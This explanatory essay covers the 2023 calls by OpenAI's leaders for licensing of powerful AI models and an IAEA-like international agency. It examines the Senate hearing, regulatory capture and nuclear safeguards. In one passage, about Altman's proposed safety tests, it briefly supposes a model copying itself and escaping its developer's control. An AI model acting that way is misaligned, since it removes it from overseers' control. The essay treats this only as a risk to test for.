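# The 2023 requests by AI company leaders for licensing and an international AI agency

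## AI companies and the idea of regulation before May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a subcommittee of the United States Senate for a new agency that would license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. Critics replied that the leading companies wanted rules that would shut out their competitors. To judge that charge, readers need to know what these companies were in early 2023 and what their leaders had already said about regulation. They also need clear definitions of "licensing" and "capture", which people in the debate often used loosely.

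### The frontier labs in spring 2023

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. There were few frontier labs in early 2023. The 11 April issue of the newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2023) described a race between OpenAI, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Some of these companies were only then turning research into products. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, had fully committed in September 2022 to selling its models, and Meta was planning to commercialise its generative AI by the end of 2023.

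OpenAI had the public's attention. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described it as a San Francisco company founded in 2015, in which a nonprofit controls a for-profit subsidiary and a cap limits what investors and employees can earn. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. OpenAI's best-known products were large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and use this ability to answer questions, draft documents and write code. It released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. Altman wrote to the senators, "Six months ago, no one had heard of ChatGPT." OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023.

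Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting it. Outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. No American law required the company to do any of this.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of 24 February 2023, OpenAI favoured independent audits before the release of new systems, and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) It wrote that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. It added that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training began, and for the most advanced developers to agree to slow the growth of the computing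 power they used. OpenAI did not ask in the post for a government with the power to refuse permission.

Four weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The critics who signed it quoted the company's "at some point" and replied, "We agree. That point is now." They called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) named Elon Musk in its headline, and the Future of Life Institute also publicized the names of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

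The pause got most of the press coverage, but the signatories also asked policymakers for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI and for tracking of highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. They also requested auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. They did not mention licensing by name, though an authority that certifies systems could come close to licensing them.

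No frontier lab announced a pause, but the debate about AI reached a wider audience that spring. Members of Congress and their constituents could try ChatGPT for themselves, and the letter's claim that the companies were in an "out-of-control race" had been widely publicised. Altman discussed AI with the president and vice-president in early May, and the Senate hearing followed eight weeks after the letter.

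### Altman's posts of 2015

Altman called for AI regulation in early 2015, in a two-part essay on his personal blog. He was then president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. OpenAI did not yet exist; its founders announced it that December.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Even without being malevolent, a system pursuing some other goal might use up resources that people depend on, and he noted that programs often achieve their goals in ways their programmers did not predict. He thought the danger was probably far off but refused to put a date on it, because software that improves itself might progress slowly and then very fast.

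The second part, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered on 6 March, contained the request. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wrote that the US government "and all other governments" should regulate the development of such systems. He thought technology in general over-regulated and made an exception where human survival was at stake. The work would need a new agency, since in his view the US government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He then listed five things that regulation should do:

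1. Observe progress. Governments would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on the technology would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they did it.
2. Require safeguards during development. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a human intervene before each new round of a program's self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside reviewers.
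3. Require operating rules for the first superhuman system. It could do no direct or indirect harm to humanity. It should detect other such systems under development but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Provide plenty of research funding for groups that complied, above all those working on safety.
5. Provide a longer-term framework for living alongside such machines, which Altman thought might at best mean some merging of humans with them.

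He doubted that the development safeguards would catch anything except accidental errors, and he admitted that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules. He expected enforcement to work largely through funding, because most venture investors and large technology companies do not want to break major laws and would steer their money towards developers who obeyed. He answered the worry that regulation would hand the lead to another country by saying that "a little bit of regulation" would not overcome America's head start. He wanted rules with "minimal drag on innovation" that would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

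This plan does not require a licence, so a company could begin work without asking anyone. The regulator's main power would be to monitor the company and, past the checkpoint, to require precautions. But like the 2023 proposals, the plan includes a dedicated agency and a level of capability beyond which stricter rules begin. Altman thanked people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic.

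### From disclosure to licensing

Much of the later argument depends on how burdensome a rule the companies were asking for. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists, mostly at Stanford, distinguishes several forms of regulation that commentators tend to confuse. A hypothetical company, Larkfield, can illustrate the differences. It has just trained a general-purpose language model and plans to offer it to the public as a chatbot, to a hospital for summarising patients' records, and to a recruitment firm for ranking job applicants.

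A disclosure law requires Larkfield to publish information about its model, which might include what data it was trained on, how it scored on standard tests and what risks the company knows of. Larkfield may then release the model, whatever readers think of the contents. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* gives California's SB 53 as a present-day example, classing it as a pure disclosure regime that gives nobody the power to block a release.

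Under registration, a developer must instead give the information to a government body, but does not need its permission to proceed. Larkfield would have to file details of the model's size, design and training with an official register and keep them up to date, or face a penalty. No official would judge whether the model was good enough. Most proposals for AI registration would also ban the use of unregistered models. A duty to file does not guarantee compliance. Guha and colleagues cite a study of US clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample had broken federal reporting rules, despite possible fines of thousands of dollars a day, which officials were reluctant to impose.

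Liability applies only after something has gone wrong. Larkfield is free to release the model, and if the hospital's summaries omit an allergy and a patient dies, the family can sue. It is unsettled whether they should sue Larkfield, which developed the model, or the hospital, which chose to deploy it. New York City's law on automated hiring makes the employer responsible for having the tool audited. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful in proportion to what it can lose, so it is poorly suited to preventing a disaster that would cost more than the company owns.

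Use-based regulation attaches rules to particular applications of AI, such as hiring or medicine, rather than to the model itself. A recruitment tool would fall under employment rules and some hospital uses under medical rules, while a chatbot used for neither purpose would not be covered by either. Such rules can be strict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. The lowest class faces general controls after reaching the market, while riskier devices may need approval first. The FDA had approved 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, the first of them in 1995, so the United States was already licensing some uses of AI when Altman asked it to license models.

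If the law requires pre-deployment testing, Larkfield must check its model for dangerous abilities before release, or let outsiders do so. This is a heavier burden if the model has to meet a standard than if Larkfield only has to report a bad result and can release the model anyway. Governments can also arrange voluntary tests. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes a US executive order of June 2026 that allows labs to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily and explicitly states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

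Licensing forbids an activity until a public body grants permission, which it can later withdraw. Larkfield would have to apply, submit its evidence and wait for a decision, and the body could refuse. Guha and colleagues give the example of vaccines. Before a vaccine can go on sale, the manufacturer must submit its laboratory and clinical studies to the FDA, which reviews them at length and sometimes inspects the factory. A legislature could require Larkfield to get such permission before training a model or only before releasing it.

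A rule's place on this scale does not always show how strict it is in practice. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty works as a licence or a ban if it is so expensive that only giant companies can meet it. Pesticide "registration" in American law is a permission granted after a review of costs and benefits. Strict rules for medical uses can burden a company more than a light testing duty on every model. It is therefore safer to classify a rule by whether an official can refuse permission than by its label. This distinction matters for 2023 because Altman asked in writing for "a combination of licensing or registration requirements", which covers both a rule that lets the state refuse and one that does not.

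### Two meanings of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation, or of a regulator, to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Some scholars use the term more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who uses it for the ways in which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, any successful lobbying counts, including lobbying for a good law. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply the term only when the public loses and the loss comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

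An industry can capture an agency that already exists. The agency's staff may depend on the industry for information, hope to work there later, or come to see problems as the industry sees them. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older, while satisfying the public's demand for supervision. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

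An industry can also get a protective rule from the legislature, without corrupting the people who enforce it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His examples included the occupational licences that American states require. The usual benefit is an entry barrier, a cost or rule that protects established firms by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Suppose Larkfield persuades Congress to require every developer to run a safety programme costing $50 million a year, which Larkfield can afford but a start-up cannot. Even if the inspectors are entirely honest, the law protects Larkfield more the more faithfully they enforce it.

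A rule that suits big firms is not necessarily a product of regulatory capture. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American cotton mills were subject to a federal limit on workplace dust, and the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped pressing for changes once they complied. He presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the limit would also explain why the firms stopped. They want anyone alleging capture to offer an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause at least an appreciable part of that shift.

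Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry has shaped a rule in its favour, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. A licence for AI models could therefore enrich OpenAI and still be worth having. Companies can also get rules weakened or removed against the public interest. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture and think it has been the more common complaint in recent decades.

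In May 2023 the United States had no agency dedicated to AI, so a warning about agency capture was a prediction, like Olney's letter, but it had some basis. *Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: fast technical change, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. The frontier labs met all three, and any new agency would have had to learn much of its subject from them. The complaint that a licence would itself be a barrier to entry did not depend on how future officials behaved, and critics could immediately test it against the companies' proposals.

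## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman made his request at a hearing that lasted nearly three hours. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording of software imitating his voice to read remarks written by ChatGPT. He called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI". He said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and now had to do better with AI. Most of the senators who spoke after him made the same comparison.

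The three witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Marcus had founded AI companies and was well known for arguing that current AI systems were unreliable.

### What Altman asked for

In his written testimony, Altman said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He wanted companies to test their most powerful models internally and with outsiders before release, and to publish the results. A wide range of experts and organisations would write and update the standards. He did not propose a new agency in the written testimony.

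In his spoken request, Altman told the senators that the government "might consider" a combination of "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). This request left out registration, and with it the option of a rule under which no official could refuse permission. It was also more tentative, since Altman said "might" rather than "should" and introduced the idea with "for example".

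Both versions covered the development of models as well as their release, so a company might have needed permission before it began training. Altman returned to this point when Hawley asked whether he supported the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Altman did not support it, and said that audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training" were what mattered. A model cannot be tested before it exists, so he presumably meant conditions on the developer or its plans, but nobody asked him to explain. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, had no plans to do so in the next six months, and saw no danger that would stop it from training its next model.

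The agency came up during questioning. Marcus recommended one to Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, its senior Republican, then pressed Altman on the subject. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether the same should apply to tools like Altman's. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about an agency, and that it should clearly be able to take a licence away. Altman had already wanted a new agency in 2015, but that morning a senator put both the agency and the revocable licence to him.

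### The three-part plan

Altman gave his fullest answer to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day".

Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence if a developer did not comply with safety standards. The standards would consist of specific tests for dangerous abilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto computers outside its developer's control. Finally, he would require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would say whether a model met the standards.

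Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, would therefore need a licence for any model above the threshold. As a condition of the licence, it would have to test the model before deployment, let outside experts check the results, and keep the model off the market if it failed the tests.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend people who were qualified. He also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. The offer illustrates how a new agency might have relied on the labs for staff as well as information, though Altman made it in reply to a question and it would be unfair to infer a plan from it.

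After the hearing, Kennedy also asked in writing for a list of the tests a model has to pass. In his reply of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks and what the company had done about them. He also wrote that, in deciding what to release, OpenAI had a safety board review models likely to be much more capable than their predecessors, but not models comparable to those already on the market. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as a percentage of outputs the model had to refuse in some category of risk. At other times it made a broader judgement about whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" on a stable point it believed was safe enough.

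This description was candid but did not specify tests or pass marks. Altman wrote that OpenAI and other labs were still researching standardised tests for dangerous capabilities. The second part of his plan therefore depended on tests that nobody had finished developing. An agency set up in 2023 would have had to develop its own or adopt whatever the labs were using.

The June answers also contain a third version of the request. Altman now supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He noted that licensing was common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He had previously offered registration as an alternative to licensing, but now he proposed both. He did not mention a new agency or independent audits.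 Durbin and Kennedy received the same paragraphs word for word, which suggests a prepared company position. Altman argued against licensing when he testified to the Senate again in 2025.

### Which models would need a licence

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He added that the number would have to change over time and might come down as developers found more efficient methods.

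Altman would have preferred to set the licensing threshold by what a model can do, which he thought harder but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman said he would rather send a considered answer later, but gave two: a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents. Before training, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can be sure of a model's abilities only by testing the finished product. This makes a capability threshold an awkward basis for deciding who needs permission to train.

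Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman answered that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it to apply as models approached artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time. Presumably neither GPT-4 nor a rival's attempt to match it would have needed a licence. This weakens the suspicion that Altman wanted to stop competitors from catching up with GPT-4. It also means that OpenAI would not have faced the burden of licensing until later.

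His example of persuasion fits poorly with that answer. Earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. A law that used "can influence a person's beliefs" as its test might well have covered chatbots already on sale.

Altman also did not settle who would set the threshold. He told Ossoff that choosing the capabilities was "up to you all", meaning Congress. In his written testimony, he had proposed that a broad group of experts and organisations write safety standards, but he did not say who would choose them or whether an agency could overrule them. In June he still listed how to define the models as an open question.

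### Small companies and open source

Altman repeatedly asked the senators to spare small developers. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community, whose members publish models for others to download and modify. He said developers of less capable models could work under "a different framework".

Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked what dangers Congress should look out for if it created an agency. Altman first cited slowing American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. He then warned against imposing burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said. "It should be on Google." He said small developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model could also cause great harm, but he did not specify which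 things.

Marcus added regulatory capture to the list. He said Congress might appear to act while nothing really changed, and might "keep out the little players" with requirements that only big companies could meet. Marcus, a witness who supported licensing, was thus raising the main objection to Altman's proposal, minutes after Altman had raised a version of it himself. Marcus said he fully agreed with what Altman had told Welch.

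The exemption depended on the model, not the size of the company, so it was narrower than it may have sounded. If Larkfield were a start-up with twenty employees, it would not need a licence while its models stayed below the threshold. Once it built a model good enough to challenge the leading labs, it would need the same licence as OpenAI, with far less money to pay for testing and audits. In his June answers, Altman listed how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms among the questions still to be resolved.

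The treatment of open models above the threshold was just as unclear. Altman said only that less capable open models should be left alone, and no senator asked him about the others. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. Revoking a licence would therefore have much less effect on a published model, and the agency might have to forbid publication.

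Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, worried about the concentration of AI in a few companies, with or without licensing. He noted that Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Google was backing Anthropic, and said it was "terrifying" how few companies now affected so many lives. Altman agreed that only a few companies would be able to make the most advanced models, because of the resources required. He saw danger in this but also a benefit, since governments would have fewer developers to watch.

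Booker returned to the subject near the end and asked how a technology so expensive to build could spread opportunity. Altman talked mostly about businesses that pay to build products on OpenAI's models. He said they were getting a great deal of technology for little money and that a wave of new companies had resulted. He also mentioned start-ups creating their own models, and said new rules should preserve "that fire". But companies that build on OpenAI's models are its customers, and having many customers does not make the market for frontier models more competitive.

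### What IBM and Marcus wanted

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, proposed regulating AI according to how it is used, which IBM calls "precision regulation". She compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for each product depend mainly on what it is for. She said Congress should define the riskiest uses of AI and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems, test them for bias, and tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine. She said regulating AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error".

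Montgomery also wanted developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performed and what data they trained it on. These rules would only require disclosure, but they would apply to the model however it was used, so her division between the tool and its uses was not complete.

Graham asked IBM's Christina Montgomery whether the United States needed an agency for AI. "I don't think so," she said. She thought existing regulators could handle much of the work in their own fields. Asked about licences, she said some tools might "potentially" need one. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Booker later asked whether she could envisage a need for a nimble, specialised agency, she answered, "Oh, absolutely." Her position on agencies is unclear from these exchanges, but she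 consistently preferred regulating uses of AI, and IBM campaigned against licensing later that year.

Hirono raised the best objection to IBM's approach. She asked how a regulator would separate one use from another when the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's approach works well for a system that a bank buys to assess loans, but it is less obvious how it would apply to a general-purpose model whose developer cannot know what millions of users will ask.

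Marcus wanted stricter control of the companies than Altman did. He described their preferred plan as "Trust us", and said OpenAI had drifted from its original mission and become "largely beholden to Microsoft". In answer to Kennedy, he first proposed a safety review, like the FDA's, before a company released a system to about 100 million people. The developer would have to make a safety case arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. He also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall products after release, and public money for research into safer AI.

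Altman would have licensed models according to their capabilities, while Marcus was most concerned about how many people a product would reach. Marcus told Hawley that his priority was to hold back wide deployment, not research, although he had signed the letter calling for a pause. Under his approach, a start-up could release a powerful model to a million people and discover its faults there, and would face the full review only when it wanted to reach a mass market.

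Gary Marcus thought a national AI agency should have cabinet rank, because the risks were numerous and existing bodies would struggle to coordinate their work. He also wanted an international agency for AI, which he had already proposed in *The Economist*. He suggested that companies might welcome one because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Sam Altman supported the idea and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent.

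Marcus ran no frontier lab and was openly hostile to the labs' behaviour, yet he asked for a licence at least as demanding as the one Altman proposed. Evidently, a person could want licensing in May 2023 without hoping to profit from it. We can infer little about Altman's motives from this, but Marcus also vouched for them, telling the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was "very apparent physically" to him as he sat beside Altman.

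### How the senators replied

Durbin called the hearing historic. He said he could not remember representatives of large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He treated OpenAI and IBM as if they wanted the same thing. When he asked Montgomery to explain the change in attitude, she said there had been none and that IBM had been asking for precision regulation for years.

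In its account of the hearing, the law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of an agency. Graham was the most enthusiastic about licensing. He considered it the simplest approach, and thought the risk of being "taken out of business" would give companies a reason to behave. Booker pointed to the several federal agencies that regulate cars. Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency". As a precedent he mentioned the commission that Congress had created to protect farmers from the railroads. This was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Richard Olney had expected to come to share the railroads' point of view.

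Hawley made Olney's point without naming him, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the American experience for a century. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He said Congress could create a federal right of action, a law guaranteeing that anyone harmed by generative AI could take the company to court.

Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue. He said he would welcome clearer laws. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits available but thought them too slow, since a case can last a decade, and poorly suited to harms such as mass misinformation, where it may be unclear which law applies. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a suit for $100 billion. Hawley's proposal to rely on lawsuits would avoid the risk of industry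 capturing a regulatory agency, but it could not stop a dangerous model from being released, as Altman's tests were supposed to do. That September, however, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a framework that also included licensing.

Montgomery briefly appeared to side with Hawley. When Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care IBM supported fitted the idea of a private right of action, she answered, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She also asked for federal law to override state law (preemption). IBM thus opposed the new lawsuits that Hawley wanted as well as rules on the technology itself.

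Blumenthal was more worried about an agency's resources. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. He also warned that rules can help big companies get bigger and shut out competition.

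He had heard many industries say they favoured rules and then object to every actual rule. At the end of the hearing he said he sensed that these witnesses' willingness was "genuine and authentic".

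## The proposal for an international agency, May 2023

Altman had mentioned the IAEA only briefly at the hearing, as a precedent. Six days later, on 22 May, he, Brockman and Sutskever made it central to a proposal in their post *Governance of superintelligence*. The post defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

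### What OpenAI's leaders proposed

They began by proposing coordination among the leading developers, which they hoped would keep the technology safe and help society absorb it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

In February OpenAI had suggested only that the most advanced developers might agree to slow the growth of their computing power. A limit on capability is harder to obey than a limit on computing power, for the same reason that a capability threshold works poorly for licences to train models. Altman and colleagues did not propose a unit of capability, a safe rate of growth or a penalty for exceeding it.

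Such a limit would have restricted the leader first, while labs behind the frontier could have kept catching up, so it would not obviously have protected OpenAI from competitors. But it would have saved the leading labs some of the expense of racing one another, and competition authorities usually object when rivals agree to hold back their products.

Altman and colleagues also proposed an international agency, writing that the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA". It would have authority over any AI project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a model and dictate how securely they kept it. Altman and colleagues hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable. They wanted the agency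 to concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries.

"Governance of superintelligence" does not list licensing among the agency's powers. However, an authority that can restrict deployment can presumably refuse it altogether, and the proposal gives "licenses or audits" as examples of the regulation from which weaker models would be exempt. The plan therefore amounts to licensing, at least for the release of a model.

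Their third idea was technical research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. The agency they proposed, like the one Altman had described to the Senate, would therefore depend on tests that did not yet exist.

Companies and open-source projects could continue to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation. Altman and colleagues judged the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other Internet technologies. GPT-4 was therefore exempt, as it had been in Altman's answer to Hirono. The news site Quartz noted that it was unclear which future models would also be exempt.

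Under the proposal, companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what an international agency might one day require. Individual countries could then implement the requirements, and the agency would come last. National rules, which Altman had urged the Senate to adopt the week before, were now the second step. Starting with the companies could bring some safeguards sooner than legislation would, but it would also let the labs set the practices that legislators would later work from. Governments created the IAEA in the opposite order, beginning with a treaty.

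At the end of the post, Altman and colleagues gave their reasons for building the technology. One was that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail, because the cost was falling every year and the number of developers was growing. An agency that has to find every large project in the world would also need a good deal of surveillance. Their proposal is compatible with their objection if the agency only has to watch a few enormous computing centres, but the two become harder to reconcile as training gets cheaper.

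### What the IAEA does

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to ensure, as far as it can, that countries do not use its help for military ends. Under its statute, inspectors can check only projects that the agency assists and activities that governments ask it to check. Most countries have a wider obligation under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "safeguards", the agency's checks that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

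A country that signs a safeguards agreement declares what nuclear material it has and where. The IAEA's overview describes a system that is largely bookkeeping. Inspectors audit a plant's records, compare them with the government's reports and verify the stock. If the records show 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and the inspectors find 92, someone has to account for the missing eight. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and tamper-proof seals.

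The early system repeatedly missed secret sites, and Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes this weakness to the system's focus on declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in countries that had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency applied safeguards in 189 countries in 2023. Of these, 181 had a comprehensive agreement, and 136 of those also had the protocol. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field that year.

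If inspectors find a breach, the director general passes their report to the Board of Governors, a group of selected member countries. The board tells the country to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can end its assistance, ask for the return of material and suspend a country's membership rights.

Iran's case shows how slow and political the last step can be. The board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States followed, and inspectors lost access to key facilities. The board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026 (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the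 Security Council.

The IAEA publishes safety standards but does not license reactors, and it describes regulating safety as "a national responsibility". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Graham's example at the hearing, is a U.S. agency.

### OpenAI's agency and the IAEA compared

The powers that Altman and colleagues described go well beyond those of the IAEA.

| Power in OpenAI's proposal | Nearest power of the IAEA |
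|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspectors visit nuclear sites and measure material, under an agreement with the country |
| Require audits | Inspectors audit a plant's records and compare them with the government's reports |
| Test compliance with safety standards | The agency writes standards, but checks compliance only in projects it assists or at a country's request |
| Restrict deployment | It cannot shut a national reactor; it can only withdraw its own help and materials |
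| Set levels of security | It must protect material in its own stores, but its statute gives it no general power over security at national plants |
| Track computing power and energy | It keeps account of nuclear material |
| Back a limit on yearly growth in capability | It has no such power |

The first two rows and the tracking of inputs match fairly well. In other respects, OpenAI's agency would resemble a national licensing body with worldwide authority. Its inspectors would have to judge whether a product was safe, whereas a safeguards inspector needs to know where the uranium is.

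Other parts of the proposal have nuclear precedents outside the IAEA. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their numbers of ready-to-use nuclear weapons, which is closer to a limit on capability than anything in the IAEA's safeguards. The joint government project resembles the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War for an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports one explanation for the plan's failure, which is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Critics of OpenAI similarly accused companies of trying to lock in their own dominance.

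### Uranium, chips and copies

Nuclear safeguards work because nuclear weapons require special materials, such as enriched uranium, that inspectors can detect from tiny traces. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), an article for the London think tank Chatham House, argued that AI has no such bottleneck. AI is mostly software, and people use it for a very wide range of purposes.

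Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replied that this is true of a finished model but not of the process that creates it. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. He cited an estimate that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. He also counted only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips, compared with between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of export-controlled nuclear-related equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium.

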